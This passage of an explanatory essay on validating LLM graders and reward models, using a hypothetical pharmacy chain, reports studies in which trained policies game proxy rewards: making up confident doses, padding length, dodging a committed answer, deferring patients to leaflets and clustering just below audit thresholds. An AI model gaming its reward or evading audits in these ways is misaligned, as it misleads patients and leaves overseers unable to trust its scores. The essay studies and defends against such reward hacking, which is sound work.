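The Qwen proxy rewarded confident specifics, and the Llama proxy rewarded displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. The policies already made up a great deal before training, so the larger change was the refusal to answer. In the pharmacy, the Qwen proxy would encourage an assistant that makes up a dose, and the Llama proxy would encourage one that tells the patient to consult the leaflet. The chain could not tell from the validity coefficients which assistant it would get.

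Neither proxy penalized responses for agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, so those responses scored much higher than they deserved. Agreeing still didn't become more common in training, because the proxies scored it no higher than disagreeing. A feature that a grader fails to detect may therefore be less urgent than one it rewards.

#### Length that no early test would find

In responses from before training, length raised the proxy and gold scores by almost the same amount. For the Llama proxy, the slopes of the two scores against length differed by 0.004. A developer testing for length bias at that point would have found almost none, yet length accounted for 14% to 30% of the rent that built up during training.

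Wang and colleagues estimated this by comparing repeated training runs, which produced answers of different lengths to the same question at the same stage. When Qwen policies were trained on the Llama proxy, the average answer grew from 218 tokens (words or parts of words) to 847, and by then a given increase in length raised the proxy score about three times as much as the gold score. The estimate is a correlation, and formatting, which often changes with length, may explain some of the effect. Subtracting a length effect measured before training removed almost none of the effect. The length adjustments described earlier have the same weakness if a developer fits them only once, before training.

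#### Checking responses during training

Wang and colleagues also tested audits, in which they gave a random share of responses the gold score instead of the proxy score and subtracted a fine if the rent was unusually high. They kept the expected fine constant, so the fines were larger when audits were rarer. Two other language models then compared the policy's answers before and after training.

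| Share of responses audited | Size of fine | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| 5% | None | 68.0% |
| All | None | 75.7% |

Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones, probably because a huge penalty on a few responses dominates the update. The most extreme penalty signal was nearly four times as large at a 2% audit rate as at a 20% rate.

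Frequent audits also put more of the true score into training, which could explain part of the result. Wang and colleagues think the fines caused most of the effect, because audits of 5% without fines helped only slightly. They didn't try 20% without fines, so it's unclear how much the fines contributed in the best of the three audited conditions. They ran these tests on only one combination of policy and proxy.

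Auditing suspicious responses, where the proxy's score was much higher than another reward model's, gave a win rate of 73.1%. But it was no more effective per audit than random checking, and the share of responses it flagged grew from the planned 5% to 8.2% as the policy changed. Responses showed a faint sign of clustering just below the audit threshold, though the difference from random audits could be chance.

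### What happens when a developer corrects one feature

Penalizing length to stop answers from getting longer has worked poorly in several experiments. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, a length penalty kept answers short but reduced the win rate from 66.6% to 60.4%. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The correction did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

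Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Features such as length, confidence and flattery are correlated, and each partly predicts quality. If a developer removes the reward for one, the policy can still raise its score through the others. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a reward model, with and without a per-token penalty.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
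|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer states more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage but weaker evidence about how. Hedges and explanations take up words, so a model trained to be brief may drop them just to save words, even if the reward model doesn't reward confidence. The result would be equally bad for the pharmacy chain either way, because an answer about ashwagandha would lose the sentence saying that few trials exist.

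Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can't rule out such outcomes by testing a correction on a fixed set of responses. They construct four cases with the same responses, reward model and correction, and vary only the policy that training starts from. Every statistic computed on the responses is the same in all four cases, even if the developer knows each response's true quality. After training, one policy has improved cleanly, another has improved but picked up a new bias, a third has swapped one bias for another without improving, and the fourth has got worse. The proof shows that a fixed sample can mislead a developer, but not how often this happens in practice.

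In one real example, a published correction for length cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across a whole benchmark. But among answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models all favored shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before.

Lamparth and colleagues propose selecting responses or training a model with the corrected scores, doing the same with the uncorrected scores, and comparing the resulting responses. The comparison should cover quality and at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), though it only covers the features the developer lists. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed was reported in enough detail to show that it removed a bias without creating another.

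### When the warning measure shares the reward's faults

A developer also has to check that a measure of some feature really measures it. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted case citations, legal jargon and total words but ignored whether the answer was right. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, almost entirely because the share of responses ending with the required "Yes" or "No" fell from 90% to 11%.

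Sahoo and Shenk suggest that the model learned to avoid committing to an answer, but they acknowledge that its answers may instead have been cut off. They capped responses at 256 tokens and asked for the answer on the last line, and the reward for length pushed responses up to the cap. They trained the model only once and haven't yet tested it with a higher cap. The reward caused the failure under either explanation, but the failure would carry over to a system that gives responses room to finish only if the model had learned to avoid answering.

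The researchers had designed a Confidence Theater Score to detect this problem by measuring how lawyerly a response looks. It combines the same three features, with a weight of 0.40 for each citation, 0.35 for each legal term and 0.25 for each word, so one citation counts as much as 1.6 words. Responses averaged fewer than one citation but well over a hundred words, so the score measured almost entirely length. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98, near its maximum, as responses grew to fill the available space.

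A panel of lawyers might well have approved the score's three ingredients, but checking whether the finished score correlated with length would have exposed the fault in minutes. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a measure used to monitor training must not depend on the features that increase the reward.

### Faking and coaching on hiring tests

Employers face a milder version of this problem. Applicants may exaggerate their virtues on a personality questionnaire, which psychologists call faking, or pay for test coaching.

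Whether coaching reduces a test's validity depends on what it teaches. A course that teaches technicians to diagnose network faults should raise both their scores and their later performance. A course that teaches them that the longest option in a multiple-choice question is usually correct raises only their scores.

The evidence on whether faking lowers validity is mixed. *Criterion-Related Validities of Personality Constructs and the Effect of Response Distortion on Those Validities* (Hough, Eaton and colleagues, 1990) found that US soldiers could distort their answers when told to, but validity held up among people who seemed to describe themselves too favorably. *Faking and Selection* (Mueller-Hanson, Heggestad and Thornton, 2003) found lower validity among participants given an incentive to score well, especially the high scorers. Employers hire from the top of the range, and best-of-n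 picks the top-scoring answer, so average validity can understate the harm from faking.

Faking changes the ranking of applicants only when some exaggerate more than others. Each applicant has only a few attempts and usually learns little about how the scoring works. But in a single training run by Wang and colleagues, the proxy scored about 307,000 responses, and the policy changed after every 512.

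Faking also doesn't change job performance. An applicant who exaggerates their patience will be as patient on the job as they would have been anyway. But when a policy learns to pad its answers, patients receive the padded answers. Because one policy writes all the answers, they can all acquire the same fault. The grader might still rank them correctly against one another, with a validity coefficient as high as before, even though every answer had become worse.

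### Revalidating during training

A validity study therefore describes a grader's scores for one policy at one time. A chain that keeps training its assistant needs to repeat the study, and the new study has to measure more than a correlation.

Suppose the chain saves a copy of the assistant at several points in training. At each point, it could give 200 questions to both the current assistant and the original one. Pharmacists would check the answers in random order, without knowing which assistant wrote each answer or what score it received. Including the original assistant's answers each time matters because the pharmacists may become stricter or more lenient between checks.

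The chain would first compare the gain in score with the gain in quality. If the grader's validity was 0.5 at the start and the average score has risen by 1.5 standard deviations, Brogden's formula predicts that quality will have improved by 0.75 standard deviations. Suppose the pharmacists find an improvement of only 0.3. With 200 questions the margin of error is about 0.2, so the shortfall of 0.45 is too large to be sampling error, and the chain should stop training on these scores.

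The check should also have the current assistant answer each question twice, to see whether the grader still scores the better answer higher. This part is less precise. A coefficient of 0.50 from 200 such pairs has a 95% interval of about 0.39 to 0.60, so it could miss a modest decline.

The pharmacists' form should cover the specification's harmful features, and software can track length and formatting. Someone should also read the highest-scoring answers without a form, because a list written before training might not have included "tells the patient to look it up", which became the main fault of the policies trained on the Llama proxy.

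How often to do this depends on how fast the policy changes. In a pilot run by Wang and colleagues, the policy had already moved further than best-of-150 would take it before the first scheduled check, so they began checking every 10 updates. Pharmacists couldn't check that often. It would be more practical to use a slower, stronger grader for the frequent checks and bring in the pharmacists at a few fixed points, or earlier if the two graders' scores start to diverge. The pharmacists would need to check the stronger grader too, since it may share the weaker one's faults. None of the training experiments described here used human experts for this, so the cost and the best schedule are guesses.

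Random audits like those Wang and colleagues tested could supply some of the data, because a random sample of responses isn't restricted to a narrow range of scores. But once audit scores enter the reward, the policy trains on them too. Wang and colleagues therefore used separate judges to evaluate the audited policies, and the chain would also have to keep some pharmacists' checks out of training.

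If a check fails, developers can return to the last copy that passed, collect comparisons of the assistant's recent answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should raise the final gold score by βd ln k. They didn't test the calculation's assumption that every round behaves like the first, and the benefit doesn't extend to losses from random error. Each new reward model is also a new test, so it needs its own validity study.

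Best-of-n with an unchanged assistant needs much less of this work. The assistant's answers stay the same from month to month, so a study that covers the high-scoring answers still applies until patients start asking different questions or someone updates the assistant or the grader.

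## A full validation audit compared with existing diagnostics

The pharmacy chain now has all the parts of a validation study, from the job analysis to the checks during training. Their order matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, nobody can call an edit harmless until the specification lists the features that should not affect the score.

The figures in the audit below, including the cutoffs, are illustrative. A real developer would set the cutoffs according to how much harm a wrong score could do.

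### The audit in order

The chain first writes down the claim it wants to make, which is that the grader ranks answers to medication questions well enough to pick the best of 16 and to train the assistant.

| Step | Who does it | What it needs | What would stop the grader's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Job analysis | An analyst and 20 pharmacists | 500 patient messages, 60 critical incidents, task ratings | The grader lacks facts that a critical requirement depends on |
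| 2. Rubric review | Ten pharmacists who did not write the rubric | The finished rubric and the task list | A critical task has no criterion, or an unscored feature carries points |
| 3. Repeated scoring | An engineer | 100 answers, with five scores each under reworded instructions | Reliability is below 0.70 |
| 4. Controlled edits | An engineer, with two pharmacists to check the edits | 300 edited pairs, 100 of which include a dangerous version | The grader prefers a dangerous version even once |
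| 5. Outcome study | Two pharmacists who can't see the scores | 300 new questions with two answers each | The lower confidence limit for validity is below 0.30 |
| 6. Bias regressions | A statistician | The scores and ratings from step 5 | Both regressions show too much credit for an unscored feature |
| 7. Trial training run | Engineers and four pharmacists | 200 questions at each of three checkpoints | Quality rises clearly less than the scores predict |
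| 8. Report | The developer and an outside reviewer | Records of steps 1 to 7 | The reviewer can't trace a claim to a result |

A reward model has no rubric, so in step 2 the pharmacists would review the raters' instructions and a sample of the preference data instead.

Steps 1 to 4 need no outcome data, so auditors can reject a bad grader before pharmacists spend weeks rating answers. A failure usually leads to a repair, and auditors then have to repeat every step the repair could affect. For example, adding a line to the rubric changes the scores, which means starting again from step 2.

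Whoever runs the chain should set the cutoffs in advance and use new answers in step 5. Otherwise they could keep rewording the grader's instructions until the coefficient happened to pass. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of 45 questions for documenting LLM graders, asks developers to record whether they changed the criteria while tuning the grader and how they decided to stop.

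Even a perfect result in step 4 leaves some doubt. A grader that prefers the dangerous version 3% of the time would still get through 100 pairs without an error about one time in twenty. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, the chain needs about 300 dangerous pairs.

In step 5, two pharmacists rate each answer because the average of two ratings is more reliable than a single rating. If one pharmacist's ratings have a reliability of 0.64, the average has a reliability of 2 × 0.64 / (1 + 0.64), or 0.78.

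### How many questions the outcome study needs

Suppose the grader's true validity is 0.30 and the chain wants an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold. The conversion used earlier for the Meta study turns 0.30 into a z of 0.31, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). To have that chance, the expected z must be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, standard errors above zero. So

n = (2.80 / 0.31)² + 3 ≈ 85

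If a study of 85 questions finds a correlation of exactly 0.30, the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.48. That is enough to detect a correlation, but not to meet the cutoff in step 5, which requires the whole interval to lie above 0.30. A grader with a true validity of 0.50 would need about 140 questions for an 80% chance of passing. The other questions in the sample of 300 let the chain look at two or three kinds of question separately. Emergencies need their own sample. If they make up 2% of messages, the chain would have to draw about 4,250 messages at random to find 85 emergencies, so it should search its records for them instead.

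Each case here is one question, which contributes one difference in score between two answers and one difference in the pharmacists' ratings. Scoring the same answer again adds very little, because a grader that misreads an answer once will tend to misread it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, across 42 combinations of model, prompt and data, even an unlimited number of verdicts on the same item was worth only between 1.04 and 3.13 independent verdicts.

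### When the claim is about models

The chain might instead want to show that assistants with higher average scores give better answers, so that it can choose a supplier by score. If it collects 1,000 answers from each of five assistants, it has 5,000 scores but only five averages to compare with five measures of quality. With five data points, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant. Collecting another thousand answers from each assistant would make the averages more precise but wouldn't add data points.

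The general problem is clustering. If N responses come in groups of m, and responses in the same group have a correlation of ρ, their effective number is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, has about 45 variants of each underlying rule. A model that gets one variant right usually gets the others right too, with a correlation of about 0.90. The number of questions must therefore be divided by about 40, which leaves the equivalent of only around 130 independent questions. The benchmark can't statistically distinguish three leading models whose scores are within a point of one another. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in eight Gemini models, 8,830 responses to the same 350 prompts were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. The main results held up after the correction, but the published confidence intervals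 were less than half as wide as they should have been.

Both corrections are for repeated questions, but a claim about models in general also needs many models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) treats each model as one case when it compares questionnaire scores with human ratings of the models' behavior. By the formula above, 25 independent cases give at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.53 or larger. Models from one company often share training data and methods, so there are probably fewer than 25 independent cases.

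Using too few questions can also make a comparison of models imprecise. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reports a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.84 for how well an older automatic metric ranked summarization systems. The paper attributes much of that width to rankings that changed with the choice of documents. Scoring more summaries narrowed the interval.

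### What the report may claim

Suppose the grader passes every step, with a coefficient of 0.46 and a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.54. The audit would then support the claims that this version of the grader ranks pairs of this assistant's answers to the chain's patients moderately well by pharmacists' standards, and that answer quality rose with the score up to the last checkpoint of the trial run.

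The report could not claim that patients take their medicines more safely, because only the follow-up calls could measure that. It also could not claim that the result applies to another assistant or to training beyond the last checkpoint.

The questions in *LLJ Cards* would make a good template for most of the report. They cover who the evaluation is for, what the criteria miss, what harm a wrong result could do, and when the developer will retire the grader. Chehbouni and colleagues observe that people who use LLM graders usually validate them by correlating the scores with one reference measure, which captures only one aspect of validity. Their list of uses for a grader includes training, but none of the 45 questions is specifically about whether scores stay valid once a model trains on them, so the chain would have to add the results of step 7.

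### Which faults each method can find

A developer with less time might run only some of these steps. The table shows what each method can find. "Training curves" here means comparing the score with a separate measure of quality as training proceeds.

| Fault | Content validation | Criterion validation | Controlled edits | Training curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant criterion, such as "sounds authoritative" | Yes. Pharmacists vote it down. | Partly. It lowers the coefficient, but so do other faults. | Partly. They show that tone raises the score, but not whether it should. | Partly. Answers become more authoritative, and someone has to recognize that as a fault. |
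| A missing criterion, such as emergency advice | Yes. Matching criteria to tasks exposes the gap. | Partly. The sample must contain enough emergencies. | Partly. Deleting the advice leaves the score unchanged, if anyone tries it. | Partly. Quality may stall, but the curve doesn't show why. |
| Wrong weights | Partly. Votes can show that the order is wrong, but they don't set exact points. | Partly. A regression on separate criteria can estimate weights from a large sample. | Partly. They measure what each feature earns, and the job analysis must supply what it should earn. | Partly. Answers may lose an underweighted feature, but only after training has begun. |
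| A feature rewarded though no rubric names it | No. There is no line to vote on. | Partly. The two regressions can reveal it if quality and the feature vary separately. | Yes. Changing only that feature changes the score, if anyone thinks to test it. | Partly. The feature becomes more common, if anyone tracks it. |
| Biased outcome labels | Partly. Experts can review the rating form, but not how raters use it. | No. A bias that the grader shares raises the coefficient. | Partly. Giving edited pairs to the raters can expose their bias. | No. A quality measure with the same bias rises along with the score. |
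| An exploit that appears only in training | No. Experts see the rubric before the exploit exists. | No. A study done before training contains no such answers. | Rarely. The edits start from answers that the assistant already writes. | Yes. Quality stops rising while the score continues to rise. |

These entries follow from how the methods work and from separate studies of each one. Aich and colleagues planted faults in rubrics but tested only rubric-based measures. A direct comparison would plant all six faults and try all four methods on each.

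Controlled edits find something in nearly every row, which helps explain their popularity. But in most rows they depend on someone knowing what the job requires or guessing which feature to change. Criterion validation never gets a "yes", because one coefficient combines the effects of every fault. It is useful because it shows how much the faults matter together. A grader could fail several edit tests by tiny amounts and still rank answers well.

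Rubric wording can also influence a verdict in ways that none of the six rows captures. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a classifier that read only the criteria, without the responses, predicted LLM graders' verdicts on the medical benchmark HealthBench better than chance. Some of this predictability is expected, since some criteria are harder to meet than others. To test whether wording also contributes, the chain could include a step that gives the grader answers that fail every criterion. If the grader often marks some criteria as met anyway, their wording may be the cause.

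### What hiring companies have tried

Hiring companies have already applied something like steps 1 to 6 to automatic scorers. *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection* (Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues, 2023) collects six studies from working hiring systems. The studies used language models that are tiny by current standards, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, but the procedures are still relevant.

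One of the studies covers almost the whole sequence. An employer wanted to score applicants' written answers to problems that a new manager would face. A consulting firm analyzed the job, and the employer's experts explained what separated good answers from bad ones and confirmed the scoring scales. Trained raters then scored 500 to 1,000 answers on each of ten competencies. The employer used two of the competencies, and the automatic scores for each correlated 0.77 with the raters' scores. But the combined score correlated only 0.07 with supervisors' ratings of overall performance for 260 managers, or 0.11 after correction. Chance alone could easily produce a correlation of 0.07 in a sample of that size.

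So a scorer can closely reproduce expert judgments about content that came from a job analysis and still predict very little about the outcome. Supervisors' ratings are a poor measure of performance, which may hide a stronger relationship. Even so, a developer who stopped at the 0.77 would not have seen the problem. The employer also dropped two competencies that appeared in fewer than 10% of answers, because scores for such rare content would have been hard to rely on, but the pharmacy chain could not drop emergencies just because they are rare.

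Another study looks more encouraging. Automatic scores for coaching and influencing correlated 0.27 and 0.24 with the job performance of 156 managers, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for human assessors' scores. The automatic scores also correlated 0.74 with the length of the answers, compared with 0.50 for the assessors'. The researchers argue that longer answers dealt with more of the exercise, which could well be right, but they acknowledge that they don't know what in the writing affected the automatic scores. Step 6 is meant for investigating this kind of result.

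A third study tested whether a scorer works on new questions. All seven questions were meant to measure customer service, but when scorers were trained only on other questions, their correlations with experts' scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.70. Within one type of assessment, experts who compared the questions beforehand correctly predicted where the scorers would do best and worst. Adding 200 to 267 scored answers from the new question to the training data raised two of the weakest correlations from 0.35 to 0.72 and from 0.16 to 0.61. These results support measuring validity separately for each kind of medication question. They also suggest that a few hundred expert ratings can substantially improve a scorer that works poorly on a new question.

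SIOP's 2023 recommendations on AI-based hiring assessments call for much the same evidence as for any other test: scores that relate to the job, predict performance, and are consistent and fair, with every step documented. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, reviews nearly 20 studies and concludes that automatic scoring can meet such principles. Campion puts its validity at about 0.20 before correction and 0.40 after, similar to tests of mental ability. The doubling depends on the kind of correction that Sackett and colleagues dispute. A grader at 0.20 would fail the illustrative cutoff in step 5, but we should expect higher validity from the chain's grader because it scores the finished work. Campion also writes that machine learning is incapable of subjectivity and bias, which seems too strong, since a scorer can consistently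 give too much credit for length.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested screeners without knowing the right ranking of real applicants. Starting from 186 job descriptions, they had language models write a resume that met exactly the required qualifications, then made versions with a few qualifications added or removed. A screener should choose the resume with more relevant qualifications, or neither if the applicants are equally qualified. When the resumes differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly about 90% of the time and GPT-4o mini about 55%.

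Some models passed one of these tests and failed the other. For software engineering jobs, Gemma 3 12B picked the better resume 96% of the time but declined to choose between equal ones only 37% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B scored 72% and 96% on the same tests. Castleman and colleagues call the first measure criterion validity, but it belongs with the controlled edits in step 4 because it shows whether a screener notices a difference the researchers created and includes no information about anyone's work. The chain could build similar pairs by deleting one required fact at a time from a complete answer, but success fell by nine percentage points on average with real resumes, so results from constructed pairs are probably optimistic.

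Together, these studies suggest that steps 1 to 6 are practical for a narrow task. They provide no evidence about step 7, because nobody trained a model on the scores. Meta's published comparison of reward model scores with users' love reactions corresponds to step 5.

### Whether the full audit is worth its cost

The figures below, like the rest of the audit, are invented. They cover only the pharmacists' time, assuming four minutes to rate an answer and two to check an edited pair.

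| Step | Pharmacist hours |
|---|---|
| Job analysis (20 people, two hours each) | 40 |
| Rubric review (ten people, two hours each) | 20 |
| Checking 300 edited pairs twice | 20 |
| Rating 600 answers twice | 80 |
| Three checkpoints, with 600 answers each | 120 |
| Total | 280 |

At $75 an hour, the total comes to $21,000, which is modest for a national pharmacy chain but substantial for a small team with a dozen graders. Each further checkpoint from continued training would add 40 hours. Koenig and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate that one organization could save $210,000 a year by replacing human scoring of applications with automatic scoring. A developer that saved that much could easily pay for an audit, but savings from hiring don't carry over directly to graders.

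Most teams arguably need only controlled edits and training curves. A team that builds a coding assistant can check quality with unit tests, and its engineers can recognize padding and flattery without an expert panel. Controlled edits identify which features change the score, and training curves show whether higher scores reflect real improvement. Software can repeat both after every update, while a study based on expert ratings starts to go out of date as soon as the policy changes. For such a team, a formal job analysis would mostly confirm what the engineers already know.

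Neither method can establish which features ought to count. If deleting the caution from the ashwagandha answer raised its score, an engineer might approve of the higher score, but a pharmacist would consider it a fault. Training curves can't settle this either, because someone has to supply the measure of quality.

The choice therefore depends on whether the engineers can recognize a good answer, either themselves or with a test. If they can, edits and training curves are enough. These are not enough for medication answers, and leaving out the job analysis and rubric review would save only 60 of the 280 hours. Most of the hours go to rating answers, which the chain would still need for an independent training curve.

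Replacing the pharmacists with a panel of language models would save far more, but the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine LLM graders from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, and that the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data, a panel of 21 grader configurations beat every individual grader, although it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a developer who uses a panel should choose models from different families before adding more prompts for the same model.

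A safer way to save time is to combine the two kinds of rater. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes free software that corrects an LLM grader's averages using a random sample of human labels. At each checkpoint, a stronger grader could score all 600 answers while pharmacists rated 150 of them, which would cut the pharmacists' time from 40 hours to ten. The corrected average would be less precise than one based on 600 expert ratings, and how much less would depend on how closely the grader's scores track the pharmacists' ratings. The correction also applies only to the averages that the developer reports, so the policy would still train on the uncorrected scores.

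A small team could run a reduced version of the audit. Three pharmacists could each spend half a day listing what good answers require and reviewing the rubric, and one could then rate two answers to each of 85 questions. This would take about 23 hours of pharmacist time in total and would probably reveal a useless grader or a badly chosen criterion. But the coefficient would have a wide margin of error, and the sample would include too few emergencies to judge the grader on them, so a pharmacist would still need to review any answer about urgent symptoms.
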